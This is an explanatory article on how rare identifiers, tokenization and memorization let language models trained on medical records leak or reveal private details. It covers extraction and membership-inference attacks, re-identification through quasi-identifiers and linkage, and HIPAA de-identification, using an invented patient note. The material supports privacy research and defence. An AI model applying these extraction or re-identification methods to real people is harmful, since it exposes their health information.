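# Rare identifiers, tokenization and memorization in models trained on sensitive records

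## What rare identifiers, tokens and memorization are

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a large body of documents, called its training data or corpus, by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until the model assigns a high probability to the text that comes next in those documents. Most of what the model stores is general, such as grammar, the usual order of a medical history or the capital of France, but some of it appears in only one document. If the documents are hospital notes, court files or customer accounts, that information can include someone's phone number or diagnosis, which a stranger using the model may be able to extract.

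Whether this happens depends partly on how rare the details are. A detail can be rare in three different senses: among people, in the training data, or in the form in which the model reads it. The following invented clinic note contains examples of each.

> 14 March 2024. Anna Miller, born 9 August 1957, postcode area EX39, tel. 01632 960142, record no. 6620417. Retired piano tuner. Review of Erdheim–Chester disease, feels well. Her sister, Ruth Millichap, drives her to clinic.

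Erdheim–Chester disease is a very rare disorder in which certain white blood cells build up in the bones and organs.

### Direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers

A direct identifier is a value that names or points to one person by itself. The four in the note are the patient's name, her phone number, her record number and the name of her sister, who is not a patient. The definition is loose. Many women are named Anna Miller, but the name counts as a direct identifier because people use it to pick out one person, and it is usually enough to do so within one clinic or village. The record number belongs to exactly one patient but means little to anyone without access to the hospital's system.

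A quasi-identifier is a value that many people share but that can single someone out in combination with others. The birth date, postcode area, former occupation, diagnosis and date of the visit are all quasi-identifiers. Many people were born on 9 August 1957, many live in EX39 and many are retired piano tuners, but very few people are all three, and perhaps only one is. Even after a hospital removes the names and numbers from a note, the woman it describes may therefore still be recognizable. Population studies have measured how often such combinations are unique.

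How much a quasi-identifier reveals also depends on what the person reading it already knows. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of language models built to study memorization, describes attacks on models whose training data included biographies. Attackers who already knew most of the facts about a person inferred the missing ones with high accuracy, and they were less successful the closer they were to knowing only the name.

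### How the note becomes tokens

A model reads text as tokens rather than as letters or whole words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these units, which come from a fixed vocabulary that often has tens of thousands of entries. According to *MinGram* (Land, 2026), nearly all modern language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a method of data compression. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted BPE so that a translation system with a limited vocabulary could handle words absent from its training text. Names were a good part of that problem, making up 21 of the 100 rare words they examined in their German data.

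The algorithm starts from single letters. It counts every pair of neighbouring units in the corpus, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats this until it reaches the number of merges the developer chose. For example, a toy corpus might contain "miller" ten times, "ill" three times, "her" three times, "well" twice and "millichap" once. The pair l + l occurs 16 times, once in each of those words except "her", so the algorithm merges it first.

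| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | "miller" becomes | "millichap" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l + l | 16 | m · i · ll · e · r | m · i · ll · i · c · h · a · p |
| 2 | i + ll | 14 | m · ill · e · r | m · ill · i · c · h · a · p |
| 3 | e + r | 13 | m · ill · er | m · ill · i · c · h · a · p |
| 4 | m + ill | 11 | mill · er | mill · i · c · h · a · p |
| 5 | mill + er | 10 | miller | mill · i · c · h · a · p |

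After five merges the common surname is one token and the rare one is six. The vocabulary now has fifteen entries, the ten letters of the corpus plus one for each merge. (The version of Sennrich and colleagues also adds a marker for the end of a word, and it never merges across words.)

To tokenize new text, the program splits each word into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The surname Hiller, which never occurs in the toy corpus, becomes three tokens (h · ill · er), while Millichap, which does occur, becomes six. Fragmentation, the splitting of a word into several tokens, is therefore only a rough sign of how rare the word was in the corpus.

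Real tokenizers behave much the same way. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register through 12 tokenizers. Only 23,095 of the names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were in all of them. For example, Emily can be one token where Emilee is two, Emi and lee. More frequent names had higher odds of being a single token, and longer names had lower odds. After adjustment for frequency and length, the odds of being a single token were 3.4 times as high for names associated with men as for names associated with women, and 0.42 times as high for names associated with Black Americans as for names associated with white Americans.

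That study counted how many voters have each name. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) reports how often 608 first names appear in Wikipedia and a corpus of books, both of which were used to train the models in question. There too, most single-token names were more frequent on average than names split into several tokens.

### What probability a model gives to a string

At each step a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole string is the product of these, each one conditional on the tokens before it. In the notation of Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, where θ stands for the model's parameters:

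$$p(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_N \mid \theta) = \prod_{n=0}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \theta)$$

Suppose a tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, and the text so far is Anna Miller's note up to the dialling code 01632. A model with no information about the remaining six digits gives each correct digit a probability of about 0.1, so the probability of 960142 is about one in a million. If training on the note has raised each of the six probabilities to 0.9, the probability of the whole number is about 0.53, and the model will print it about half the time.

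The same arithmetic applies to names split into several tokens. The probability of Millichap is the product of six factors, where Miller has one, but the extra factors lower it only slightly if the early tokens largely determine the later ones. For example, if a model gives "mill" a probability of 0.02 after "Her sister, Ruth", and each of the five remaining tokens 0.99, the whole surname has a probability of 0.019.

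### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Memorization is when a model stores information about particular training examples that it could not have inferred from the rest of the data. A model that continues "Erdheim–Chester" with "disease" need not have memorized anything from Anna Miller's note, because it could have learned the phrase from any medical textbook in the corpus. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction between "unintended memorization", which is information about a specific dataset, and generalization, which is information about the process that produced the data.

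Extraction means recovering training text or facts from a model's output. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, a survey by Neel and Chang (2023), describes a common test in which a researcher gives the model the opening of a passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the rest exactly. Here the opening would end with 01632, and the researcher would check whether the model continues with 960142.

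In membership inference, the attacker already has the note, or a good guess at it, and only wants to know whether it was in the training data. The simplest method is to compute the probability the model assigns to the note and answer yes if it is above some threshold. This can do harm even if no text leaks. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients of its rare-disease clinic, learning that a patient's note was in the training data effectively reveals their diagnosis.

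*TRAP* (2026) argues that memorization measures and privacy attacks essentially compare the probability a model gives to the sensitive tokens with some reference value. Extraction also depends on the prompt, the rule for choosing each next token and the number of attempts. In practice, memorization, privacy attacks and extraction can each occur without the other two.

As an example of memorization alone, suppose training raised the probability of Anna Miller's number only from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The model stores something about her, but an attacker who sees only generated text would need about 23,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the number, and even then would have to recognize it among the wrong ones. A membership test on the whole note could easily miss a shift in six tokens. Tests can also miss memorized information that their prompts don't target. The *Hubble*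 models had chat logs in their training data, and the username behind a chat could be inferred when the prompt included a description of the persona and a request for the username. The *Hubble* paper therefore treats any measurement of memorization as a lower bound.

Extraction without memorization happens when the answer is easy to guess. If the note had also given an email address made of Anna Miller's first name, a full stop and her surname at a large mail provider, a model could produce it without having trained on the note. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how common this is in three multilingual models with public training data. The largest model reproduced about 1% of email addresses when given the 100 tokens before each one. By their measure of overlap, the prompt already implied an average of 90% of each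 recovered address, compared with 50% of each address the model missed. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by a digit or two. When they controlled for such cues, recovery fell to nearly zero in all 32 languages. These were fairly old models trained on web pages, so the result may not hold for a model fine-tuned on a clinic's own notes, but it does mean a correct email address is weak evidence of memorization.

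Longer passages are better evidence, though not conclusive. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete word for word, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of them. Every case they traced had near-duplicates left in the data. When they also deleted all text that shared any five consecutive tokens with a sequence, a model trained on the remaining data still completed about 1%, and these were increasingly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. They therefore speak only of "completion" until someone has checked that the text was in the training data.

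A membership guess can also be correct without using the model at all. Anyone who knows that the hospital trained on every note written before April 2024 can tell from the date of Anna Miller's note that it was included. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, point out that this problem affects many reports of successful attacks. Those studies compared older training text with newer text from after the model's cutoff, so the attacks could succeed just by telling old text from new. Hayes and colleagues avoided this by drawing both groups at random from the same collection. Of the 1,000 texts that their attack ranked as the most likely members, 713 were members. None could be extracted with any meaningful probability, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90%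 chance of success.

### The counterfactual test

To establish that a model memorized a record, one has to know what the model would have done without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measure this directly by training models with and without the record. For a record x, a training algorithm A and random subsets S of the training data:

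$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)]$$

M is the share of the record's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. A score near zero means that the record made no difference. (Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a model, rests on a similar comparison.)

Measuring the note's effect requires many models, because random choices in training would obscure it in a comparison of only two, one trained with the note and one without. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document was then in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models served for every document. Among news articles, one written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, while reports on stock options that followed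 a fixed template scored under 0.04. Because the method requires hundreds of training runs, the experiment used small models of about 112 million parameters.

Near-duplicates can make the test miss memorized text. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). If forty notes contain the same sentence about Anna Miller's disease, leaving out one changes very little because the other thirty-nine stay in. The score is close to zero even if the model readily prints the sentence. Testing what the model stores about her, rather than what it stores from one note, would require leaving out all her notes together.

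A measure of what a model can reproduce and a counterfactual measure of what depends on a single record can therefore rank the same texts in opposite orders. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, showed this by training a model on an artificial language and tracking three strings, one frequent, one less frequent and one rare. By a fixed standard of recall, the model memorized the frequent string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rare one last, after 12. The counterfactual measure gave the reverse order, because the frequent string shared more patterns with the rest of the data and the model could predict it fairly well without training on it.

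### Three kinds of rarity

Population rarity is how few people share a value or a combination of values. Corpus rarity is how few times a string, fact or record occurs in the training data. Token rarity is how seldom an entry of the tokenizer's vocabulary occurs there. Much of the confusion about "rare" data and memorization comes from treating the three as one. In Anna Miller's case they hardly ever agree, if her clinic has seen her forty times:

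| Detail | Among people | In the training data | Its tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Miller | a common name | common | common |
| Birth date, postcode area and occupation together | perhaps one person | together only in her notes, separately in many | common |
| Erdheim–Chester disease | very few patients | in forty notes | ordinary word fragments |
| 01632 960142 | one subscriber | once | digits, among the commonest tokens of all |

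Her name is unremarkable in every column, but she may be the only person who fits the second row, and counting words or tokens would not show this. The diagnosis is in forty notes because clinicians often paste text from an earlier note into a new one (copy-forward). It can then appear in the corpus more often than a common complaint that doctors seldom write down. The phone number is as rare as possible both among people and in the corpus, but a search for rare tokens would miss it.

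A token can also be rare even though the string it stands for is common. In the toy corpus, the fourth merge created "mill" because the pair occurred 11 times. The fifth merge then absorbed ten of those into "miller", which left "mill" with a single occurrence, in Millichap. The single-letter token "l" never occurs, because every l in the corpus is half of a double l. Sennrich and colleagues noticed the same effect in their data, where every "safeguar" had been merged into "safeguard". In one of Land's experiments, the BPE vocabulary had 32,768 learned entries, and 172 tokens occurred less than once per ten million tokens of the models' training text. Such tokens are rare because of how merging works, and they need not have any connection with rare people.

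Some definitions of memorization account for only one kind of rarity. A string is "k-eidetic memorized" if it is extractable and occurs in at most k training examples. Al Sahili and colleagues explain that a low k is more worrying because a name and phone number found in only a few documents are more likely to be private than a word found everywhere. This reasoning works for Anna Miller's phone number, which occurs in one training example, but it would make her diagnosis, which occurs in 40, look less private than the number.

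## Population studies: how rare combinations identify people

Anna Miller may be the only retired piano tuner in EX39 born on 9 August 1957. Statisticians studied combinations of details like these long before language models, because hospitals and census offices wanted to share records without revealing whose they were. Most of these studies deal with tables rather than free text, and measure how rare a combination is among people rather than in a corpus.

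### Unique in a sample, unique in a population

All the people who share the same values on a set of quasi-identifiers form a cell, such as the women in a town born on 9 August 1957. *Evaluating Common De-Identification Heuristics for Personal Health Information* (El Emam, Jabbouri and colleagues, 2006) calls a person sample unique if nobody else in the dataset has their combination of values, and population unique if nobody else in the population has it. Anyone who is population unique is also sample unique in every dataset that includes them, but someone who is sample unique is often not population unique.

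Suppose Anna Miller lives in a town of 20,000 people whose ages span 80 years. Two sexes and 365 birthdays in each of 80 years make 58,400 cells. If people fall evenly across the cells, each of the other 19,999 residents has a 1 in 58,400 chance of being in hers, so she can expect to share it with about 0.34 other people. The chance that she shares it with nobody is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{58{,}400}\right)^{19{,}999}\approx 0.71$$

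Sex and birth date alone would therefore single out about 71% of the town. If a hospital published the records of 500 residents chosen at random, about 99% of those records would be sample unique, because few of 500 people spread over 58,400 cells share one. Someone looking only at the file would think nearly every patient in it was identifiable, although about 29% of them share their sex and birth date with someone else in town.

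Real people are not spread so evenly. Crowded age groups, such as students in a university town, contain fewer unique people than the average suggests. How birthdays are spread within a year matters less. In *The re-identification risk of Canadians from longitudinal demographics*, El Emam, Buckeridge and colleagues (2011) replaced each newborn's birthday in five years of Ontario's birth register with a random one from the same year. The share of babies who were unique on birth date and mother's postcode rose only from about 94% to 98%.

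Confusing sample uniqueness with population uniqueness can lead a hospital to remove more data than necessary. Dankar, El Emam and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating the re-identification risk of clinical data sets*, give the example of a file with 14 records, nine of them sample unique. To leave no record unique in the file, a hospital would have to replace years of birth with decades and delete three records. But only two of the nine are also unique in the local voter list, so deleting those two would be enough.

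Dankar and colleagues also studied the records of about 1.5 million hospital inpatients in New York State. They found that 18% of the records had a unique combination of age, sex, first three digits of the ZIP code (the American postcode), length of stay and days since the last visit. When they drew random samples, about 18% of each sample was still unique in the full population, whatever the sample's size. Publishing only a sample therefore protects the people left out of it but leaves those included as unique as before, though an attacker has more trouble telling which of them are unique.

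A common rule for preventing unique records, k-anonymity, requires every record to have the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. For k = 5, a hospital might publish only Anna Miller's decade of birth and region, so that at least four other records match hers on both. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (Kibsgaard, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example that this is not always enough. If a study includes two women from one city and both are ill, a neighbour who knows that one of them took part learns that she is ill without knowing which record is hers. A stricter rule, l-diversity, therefore requires at least l different values of the sensitive attribute in each group of matching records.

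Kibsgaard and colleagues checked eight openly shared brain-imaging datasets. They found that combinations of details in two of the datasets could have identified 2 of 3,662 participants. The risk came mainly from demographic details such as age, income and location, while clinical scores added little.

### How few details are enough

Researchers seldom have data on a whole population, so they usually estimate population uniqueness from a sample. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) presents a statistical model that does this for individual people. The model estimates how common each value of each attribute is, such as each year of birth or number of children, and how strongly each pair of attributes is associated. It then combines these estimates with a Gaussian copula, a standard method for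 joining separate distributions into one, to estimate p(x), the probability that a random person has the combination of values x.

In a population of n people, the chance ξ that someone with this combination is unique, and the chance κ that a match on it finds the right person, are

$$\xi_x=(1-p(x))^{n-1} \qquad\qquad \kappa_x=\frac{1-(1-p(x))^{n}}{n\,p(x)}$$

The formula for ξ is the one used for the town, where p(x) was 1/58,400. The chance of a correct match is higher than the chance of being unique, because an attacker who cannot tell two people apart still picks the right one half the time. In the town, the chance of a correct match is about 0.85.

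Rocher and colleagues tested the model on data in which they could count the unique people directly. They made 210 test populations by choosing different sets of columns from five datasets, including US census records and a leaked population register from Turkey. When they trained the model on 1% of the people, its estimate of the share who were unique was off by about four percentage points on average.

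They also tested how well the model could tell which individuals were unique. They measured this with AUC, the chance that the model scores a random unique person above a random non-unique one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. When the model gave someone more than a 95% chance of being unique, it was wrong 6.7% of the time on average. These are good results, but each dataset was treated as a whole population and the largest had about 9 million people, so this doesn't directly show how accurate the model is for a country of 300 million.

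The study is best known for estimating that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people unique. The abstract applies this figure to Americans in general, but the figure is a model's estimate for Massachusetts, based on a 5% census sample. Still, far fewer attributes are enough for most people. With only ZIP code, birth date, sex and number of children, 79% of the state's residents had a better than 80% chance of being unique.

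Rocher and colleagues also applied their model to the field's most famous case. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, found the hospital record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in a dataset of state employees' records with no names. She had bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for 20 dollars. Six people on it had his birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code. According to the model, Weld had a 58% chance of being unique on birth date, sex and ZIP code, and the match had a 77% chance of being correct. If the hospital data had also included his number of children, five, the match would have had a 99.8% chance of being correct.

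Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, had reached a similar estimate from census counts. Between 150 and 175 men of Weld's age lived in the ZIP code, which gives a 62 to 66% chance that none of the others had his birthday. Barth-Jones treats this as the chance that the match was correct, whereas Rocher and colleagues also count lucky guesses between two men with the same birthday, so the two analyses differ less than they seem to. In both analyses, Weld is easier to identify than his neighbours. The area is close to Harvard and MIT, and only about 6% of its thousand or so 20-year-old men would have had a unique birth date.

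Medical records often follow a patient for years, and a longer history is more likely to be unique to one person. El Emam, Buckeridge and colleagues studied 928,708 residents of Montreal, about a quarter of the population, using their postcode at the start of each year from 1996 to 2006. One year's postcode identified almost nobody, but the sequence of postcodes was unique for 17% of people over two years, 35% over five years and 43% over eleven years, even though 48% of the residents never moved.

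The same effect can make a precaution that works for one year of data fail over several years. In Canada, data holders often publish only the first three characters of a postcode. Combined with sex and month and year of birth, those three characters made few people unique in one year of data, but close to 40% in five years of data. The exact figures differ from place to place. A full Canadian postcode covers a median of 19 people, and an American ZIP code covers a median of 2,696. Even within Ontario, postcode and year of birth made 85% of people in cities unique, but only 1% of people in the countryside.

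Anna Miller's forty visit dates form a trail of the same kind, and researchers have used such visit details as prompts to test models trained on patient records. Her diagnoses form another trail. In *The disclosure of diagnosis codes can breach research participants' privacy*, Loukides, Denny and Malin (2010) compared the diagnosis codes of 2,800 patients from a genetic study at Vanderbilt University with those of 1.2 million patients. More than 96% of the 2,800 had a set of codes that nobody else had. Replacing the codes with broader ones hardly helped, and preventing re-identification completely would have required deleting over 99% of the three-digit codes. A patient can therefore be unique without having a rare disease, because only one person may have a particular combination of common diagnoses.

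### Minimum cell sizes

Many institutions use a simpler check, suppressing any count below a minimum, often 5 or 6. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing and Minimizing Re-identification Risk in Research Data*, explain why this check is a poor guide to risk when applied to one variable at a time. They wanted to share data on about 20 million outpatient visits, collected to predict suicide attempts.

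Publishing that 4 of the 200 people in a study are Native American does not by itself identify any of them. A combination of values can identify someone even when each value is common. In the suicide data, a diagnosis as sensitive as a suicide attempt in the previous 90 days appeared more than 1,000 times in every participating health system. But the dataset had 149 indicators, and just 20 yes-or-no variables have 2²⁰, or more than a million, possible combinations. Even among millions of records, many of these combinations occur only once.

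The check is even weaker if it counts notes instead of people, because Anna Miller's forty notes would put her diagnosis well above any usual minimum.

The risk of identification depends on how many people fit the details that the dataset shares with an outside source. Suppose three records in an insurance database have the same age, sex, ZIP code and date of injury, and an attacker has a state register of car crashes with names. If the insurer covers everyone in the state, the attacker has a 1 in 3 chance of putting the right name to each record. If it covers one resident in five, about 15 people in the register will match, and the chance falls to 1 in 15. The shared details are usually the least sensitive ones, because many outsiders can get people's ages and addresses but few have a list of their psychiatric diagnoses.

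### From a unique record to a named person

Critics of this research object that uniqueness is not the same as re-identification. To name the person in a unique record, an attacker needs another source that contains both the name and the same details. For the match to be certain, that source must also include everyone who could fit the record. Barth-Jones calls the assumption that such a list exists "the myth of the perfect population register". The Cambridge voter list, for example, covered only about 55% of the city's population.

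Barth-Jones argues that Weld was identified from news coverage rather than the voter list. The governor had collapsed at a graduation ceremony on 18 May 1996. Newspapers named the hospital and reported some of his tests, his discharge the next day and his diagnosis of influenza. Anyone with the hospital data could have found his record from these facts.

Good matching sources can be hard to obtain. El Emam, Jabbouri and colleagues tried to build one for Ontario from public information, but succeeded only for doctors and lawyers, whose professional bodies publish lists of members, and not for the whole population. The attack on diagnosis codes is also hard to carry out. According to VUMC News' *Algorithm boosts protection of study subjects’ anonymity*, the attacker would need to know a person's codes, know that the person was in the study and have access to the study's database. Bradley Malin,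 who worked on the study, said it illustrated that such an attack was possible and made no claim about who would carry it out.

Few attacks on patient data have been documented. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, found 14 published attacks on data of any kind, six of them on health data. The attacks on health data identified 34% of the records on average, but the confidence interval ran from 0 to 74%, and most of the data had little protection beyond the removal of names. Only one health dataset met a recognized standard for de-identification. A team commissioned by the US health department tried to match the roughly 15,000 hospital patients in it with a commercial database, and the hospital system confirmed two of the matches, or 0.013% of the patients.

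The four people who wrote the 2011 review have an interest in the subject. According to their *Correction* (2015), they all do consulting work on de-identification, and El Emam founded a company called Privacy Analytics. But later researchers have not found many more cases. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues, 2026) had to include other kinds of data in its literature search because so few attacks on patient data had been described. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* reports that none of the six health attacks in the 2011 review involved clinical free text.

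Rocher and colleagues reply that an attacker does not need a complete list, because the attacker can estimate the chance that a match is correct. They imagine an insurer that publishes records that include breast cancer data for 1,000 customers, 1% of those it insures in California. An employer finds exactly one record that fits an employee who has spoken about having the disease. The insurer could say that the record might belong to someone else, but the employer could use a model like the researchers' to estimate how likely that is. If the chance is only 2%, the insurer's defence gives the employee little protection.

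The scarcity of published attacks is also only weak evidence of safety, because people who re-identify patients for their own benefit have no reason to publish. The 2011 review mentions an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry. The review also found that a plausible number of unpublished attacks could raise or lower its average.

Even Barth-Jones's account of the Weld case partly supports the other side. If news reports identified the governor, they did so through details they shared with the hospital data: an admission date, a diagnosis and some tests. Clinical notes contain many such details, and a patient's relatives, colleagues and neighbours may know them without consulting a register. The share of people who are unique is therefore best read as a measure of how exposed they are to someone who already knows the right facts about them,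 not as a prediction of how many will be identified.

### The two HIPAA routes

In the United States, the privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) give a hospital two ways to treat records as de-identified and then share them without a data use agreement. The first, Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove or make less precise 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, record numbers and every part of a date except the year. The list also covers places smaller than a state, although the first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. Ages over 89 go into a single category. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone.

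If Anna Miller's note came from an American hospital, Safe Harbor would change it as follows.

| In the note | What remains |
|---|---|
| Anna Miller; Ruth Millichap | nothing, since the rule also covers relatives |
| Phone number and record number | nothing |
| Born 9 August 1957 | 1957 |
| Visit on 14 March 2024 | 2024 |
| Postcode area | at most a larger area |
| Retired piano tuner | unchanged |
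| Erdheim–Chester disease | unchanged |
| Her sister drives her to clinic | unchanged, apart from the name |

The list does not mention occupations or diagnoses. A careful hospital might still remove the mention of piano tuning, because the last item on the list is "any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code". But a program that looks for names and numbers would leave it in.

The second route is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge examines the data, judges that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents how they reached that judgement. This can be stricter than Safe Harbor or looser, for example if the expert allows exact dates. Simon and colleagues used suicide data that had none of the 18 identifiers, but they still proposed deleting the health system and the year of the visit, because someone could have combined these with state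 death records.

Safe Harbor works well against the attack on Weld. Barth-Jones calculates that Weld would have shared his sex, age and three-digit ZIP code with 7,299 other men. Sweeney estimated in 2007 that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code could identify 0.04% of the US population. Both figures are for an attacker who has only these three details, but a clinical note also contains diagnoses, treatments and much about the patient's life.

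### What language models infer from de-identified notes

*Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the information removed from a patient's note a language model can infer from the remaining text. The researchers collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large hospital system in New York, and ran the notes through Philter, a program that removes identifiers. They trained a separate copy of BERT, a fairly small language model with 110 million parameters, to predict each of six details: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether their area was rich or poor, and the month and year of the note. They used 80% of the patients for training and another 10% for the final test, so no patient's notes appeared in both.

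All six models did better than chance, even when they trained on only 1,000 examples. They predicted sex with over 99.7% accuracy, but were only slightly better than chance at predicting the month. Safe Harbor allows a patient's sex, type of insurance and the year of a visit to remain in the note, so predicting those doesn't show that the rule failed. Predicting the borough is a better test of the rule, which requires the borough to be removed.

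| Text given to the model | AUC for predicting the borough |
|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 0.500 |
| Diagnosis only | 0.586 |
| De-identified note | 0.784 |
| Original note with identifiers | 0.828 |

Removing the identifiers therefore made the borough only a little harder to predict. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to links between where people live, what illnesses they have and what else their notes mention. The diagnosis-only result supports this explanation, though the signal is weak. The larger improvement with the full note is harder to interpret, because the hospital system has three sites and part of the signal could come from how staff at each site write notes. The automatic tool that removed identifiers may also have missed some place names.

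Jiang and colleagues then simulated an attack on individual patients. For each of six details, they kept the model's most likely values, then picked one person at random from everyone in a patient database who matched on all six. They tried every combination of how many values to keep for each detail, and the best one gave a 0.34% chance of finding the right patient. Without the language model, the best method was always guessing the most common values, which gave a 0.0091% chance, about 37 times lower.

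The attack assumes a database that includes every patient along with all six details, which few outsiders would have. It also estimates the chance of getting all six right by multiplying the six separate success rates, which assumes that errors in one are independent of errors in the others. On the other hand, the attack picks at random from the matching patients, whereas a real attacker could narrow the group using what the note says about the patient's job or hobbies.

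The rate also depends on the size of the database, since a longer list puts more people in each matching group. Jiang and colleagues apply 0.34% to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and conclude that over 800,000 of them would be exposed. That estimate would hold only if attackers had a separate, complete and similarly short list of patients for each hospital. The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that notes without identifiers still contain information about the removed details, and that a small model can learn to use it.

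None of this is memorization. The test patients' notes were not in the training data, so the models had to rely on general patterns, such as which illnesses are common in which borough. The population studies did not involve training on text. A model trained on Anna Miller's notes might store the fact that a retired piano tuner born in 1957 has Erdheim–Chester disease, or it might learn about piano tuners and the disease without connecting them. We cannot tell which happens by counting the people who fit that description.

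## Theory: why models store rare records and what a privacy guarantee limits

To be useful for future patients, a model trained on Anna Miller's hospital notes should learn about Erdheim–Chester disease in general and could ignore the piano tuning. But theorists have shown that the most accurate model sometimes has to store details of individual records. Others have worked out how to limit what any single record contributes to the model, and how well that limit protects a particular phone number or diagnosis.

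### The long-tail argument

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) studies classification, in which a model gives each example a label, such as the right drug for a patient. Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as patients with the same disease and complication. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, which gives the distribution a long tail. Many of the rare subpopulations therefore have exactly one example in the dataset, which Feldman calls a singleton.

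A singleton is the only training example from its subpopulation. In a dataset of n examples, storing a singleton's label is useful if its subpopulation has a frequency of about 1/n, because similar cases will probably come up again. If the subpopulation is far rarer, the label will almost never be useful. No algorithm can distinguish the two kinds of singleton by counting, because both appear once in the data.

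In an example adapted from Feldman, a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patients. Half of all its patients belong to 5,000 uncommon types, each making up one patient in 10,000. The other half belong to 50 million extremely rare types, each making up one patient in 100 million.

| | Uncommon types | Extremely rare types |
|---|---|---|
| Types that appear exactly once in the data | about 1,840 | about 5,000 |
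| Share of future patients who belong to those types | 18% | 0.005% |

A model that stores no singletons has to guess the label for 18% of future patients. A model that stores all 6,840 labels those patients correctly, and the 5,000 useless labels don't reduce its accuracy. Storing only the 1,840 useful ones would work almost as well, but nothing in the data shows which they are, so a model has to store both kinds to reach the lowest error.

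Feldman's theorem puts a price on each singleton that a learning algorithm A fails to fit, meaning that the trained model gives it the wrong label:

$$\text{error}(A)\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{singletons not fitted}],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and τ₁ is the average frequency of subpopulations that appear once in the data. In the hospital example, τ₁ is about 0.27/n. Feldman also calculates τ₁ for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n and about 17% of the examples are singletons. If there are ten possible labels, the best algorithm has an error of about 15%, and one that can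 only guess the labels of singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

Even wrong labels can be worth storing. If the hospital recorded the wrong drug for a singleton, an algorithm still does best to store that drug, as long as it was more likely to be right than any other.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The algorithm may know the overall distribution of frequencies, but not the frequency of any particular subpopulation. The label of a singleton must be hard to predict from the other examples. Members of a subpopulation must share a label, and fitting one of them must improve the model's predictions for the rest. A substantial share of the data must come from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman shows that without such subpopulations, ignoring singletons adds almost no error, however many singletons there are.

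Rare diagnoses meet these conditions fairly well. The next patient with Erdheim–Chester disease will have much in common with Anna Miller, so whatever the model stores about her treatment may help. Her record number, 6620417, doesn't help predict anyone else's, so storing it helps only if the hospital later uses the model on more of her own notes. Neel and Chang similarly distinguish memorization that long-tailed data may require from memorization of private details that has no obvious benefit for new data.

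Most of the direct evidence for the theory comes from images. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorized examples from image datasets significantly lowered accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks.

### When a model must store irrelevant details

Under Feldman's theorem, a model must store labels but not whole records. It could store which drug suits Anna Miller's type of case and still discard the detail about piano tuning. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks for which a highly accurate model must also store irrelevant details.

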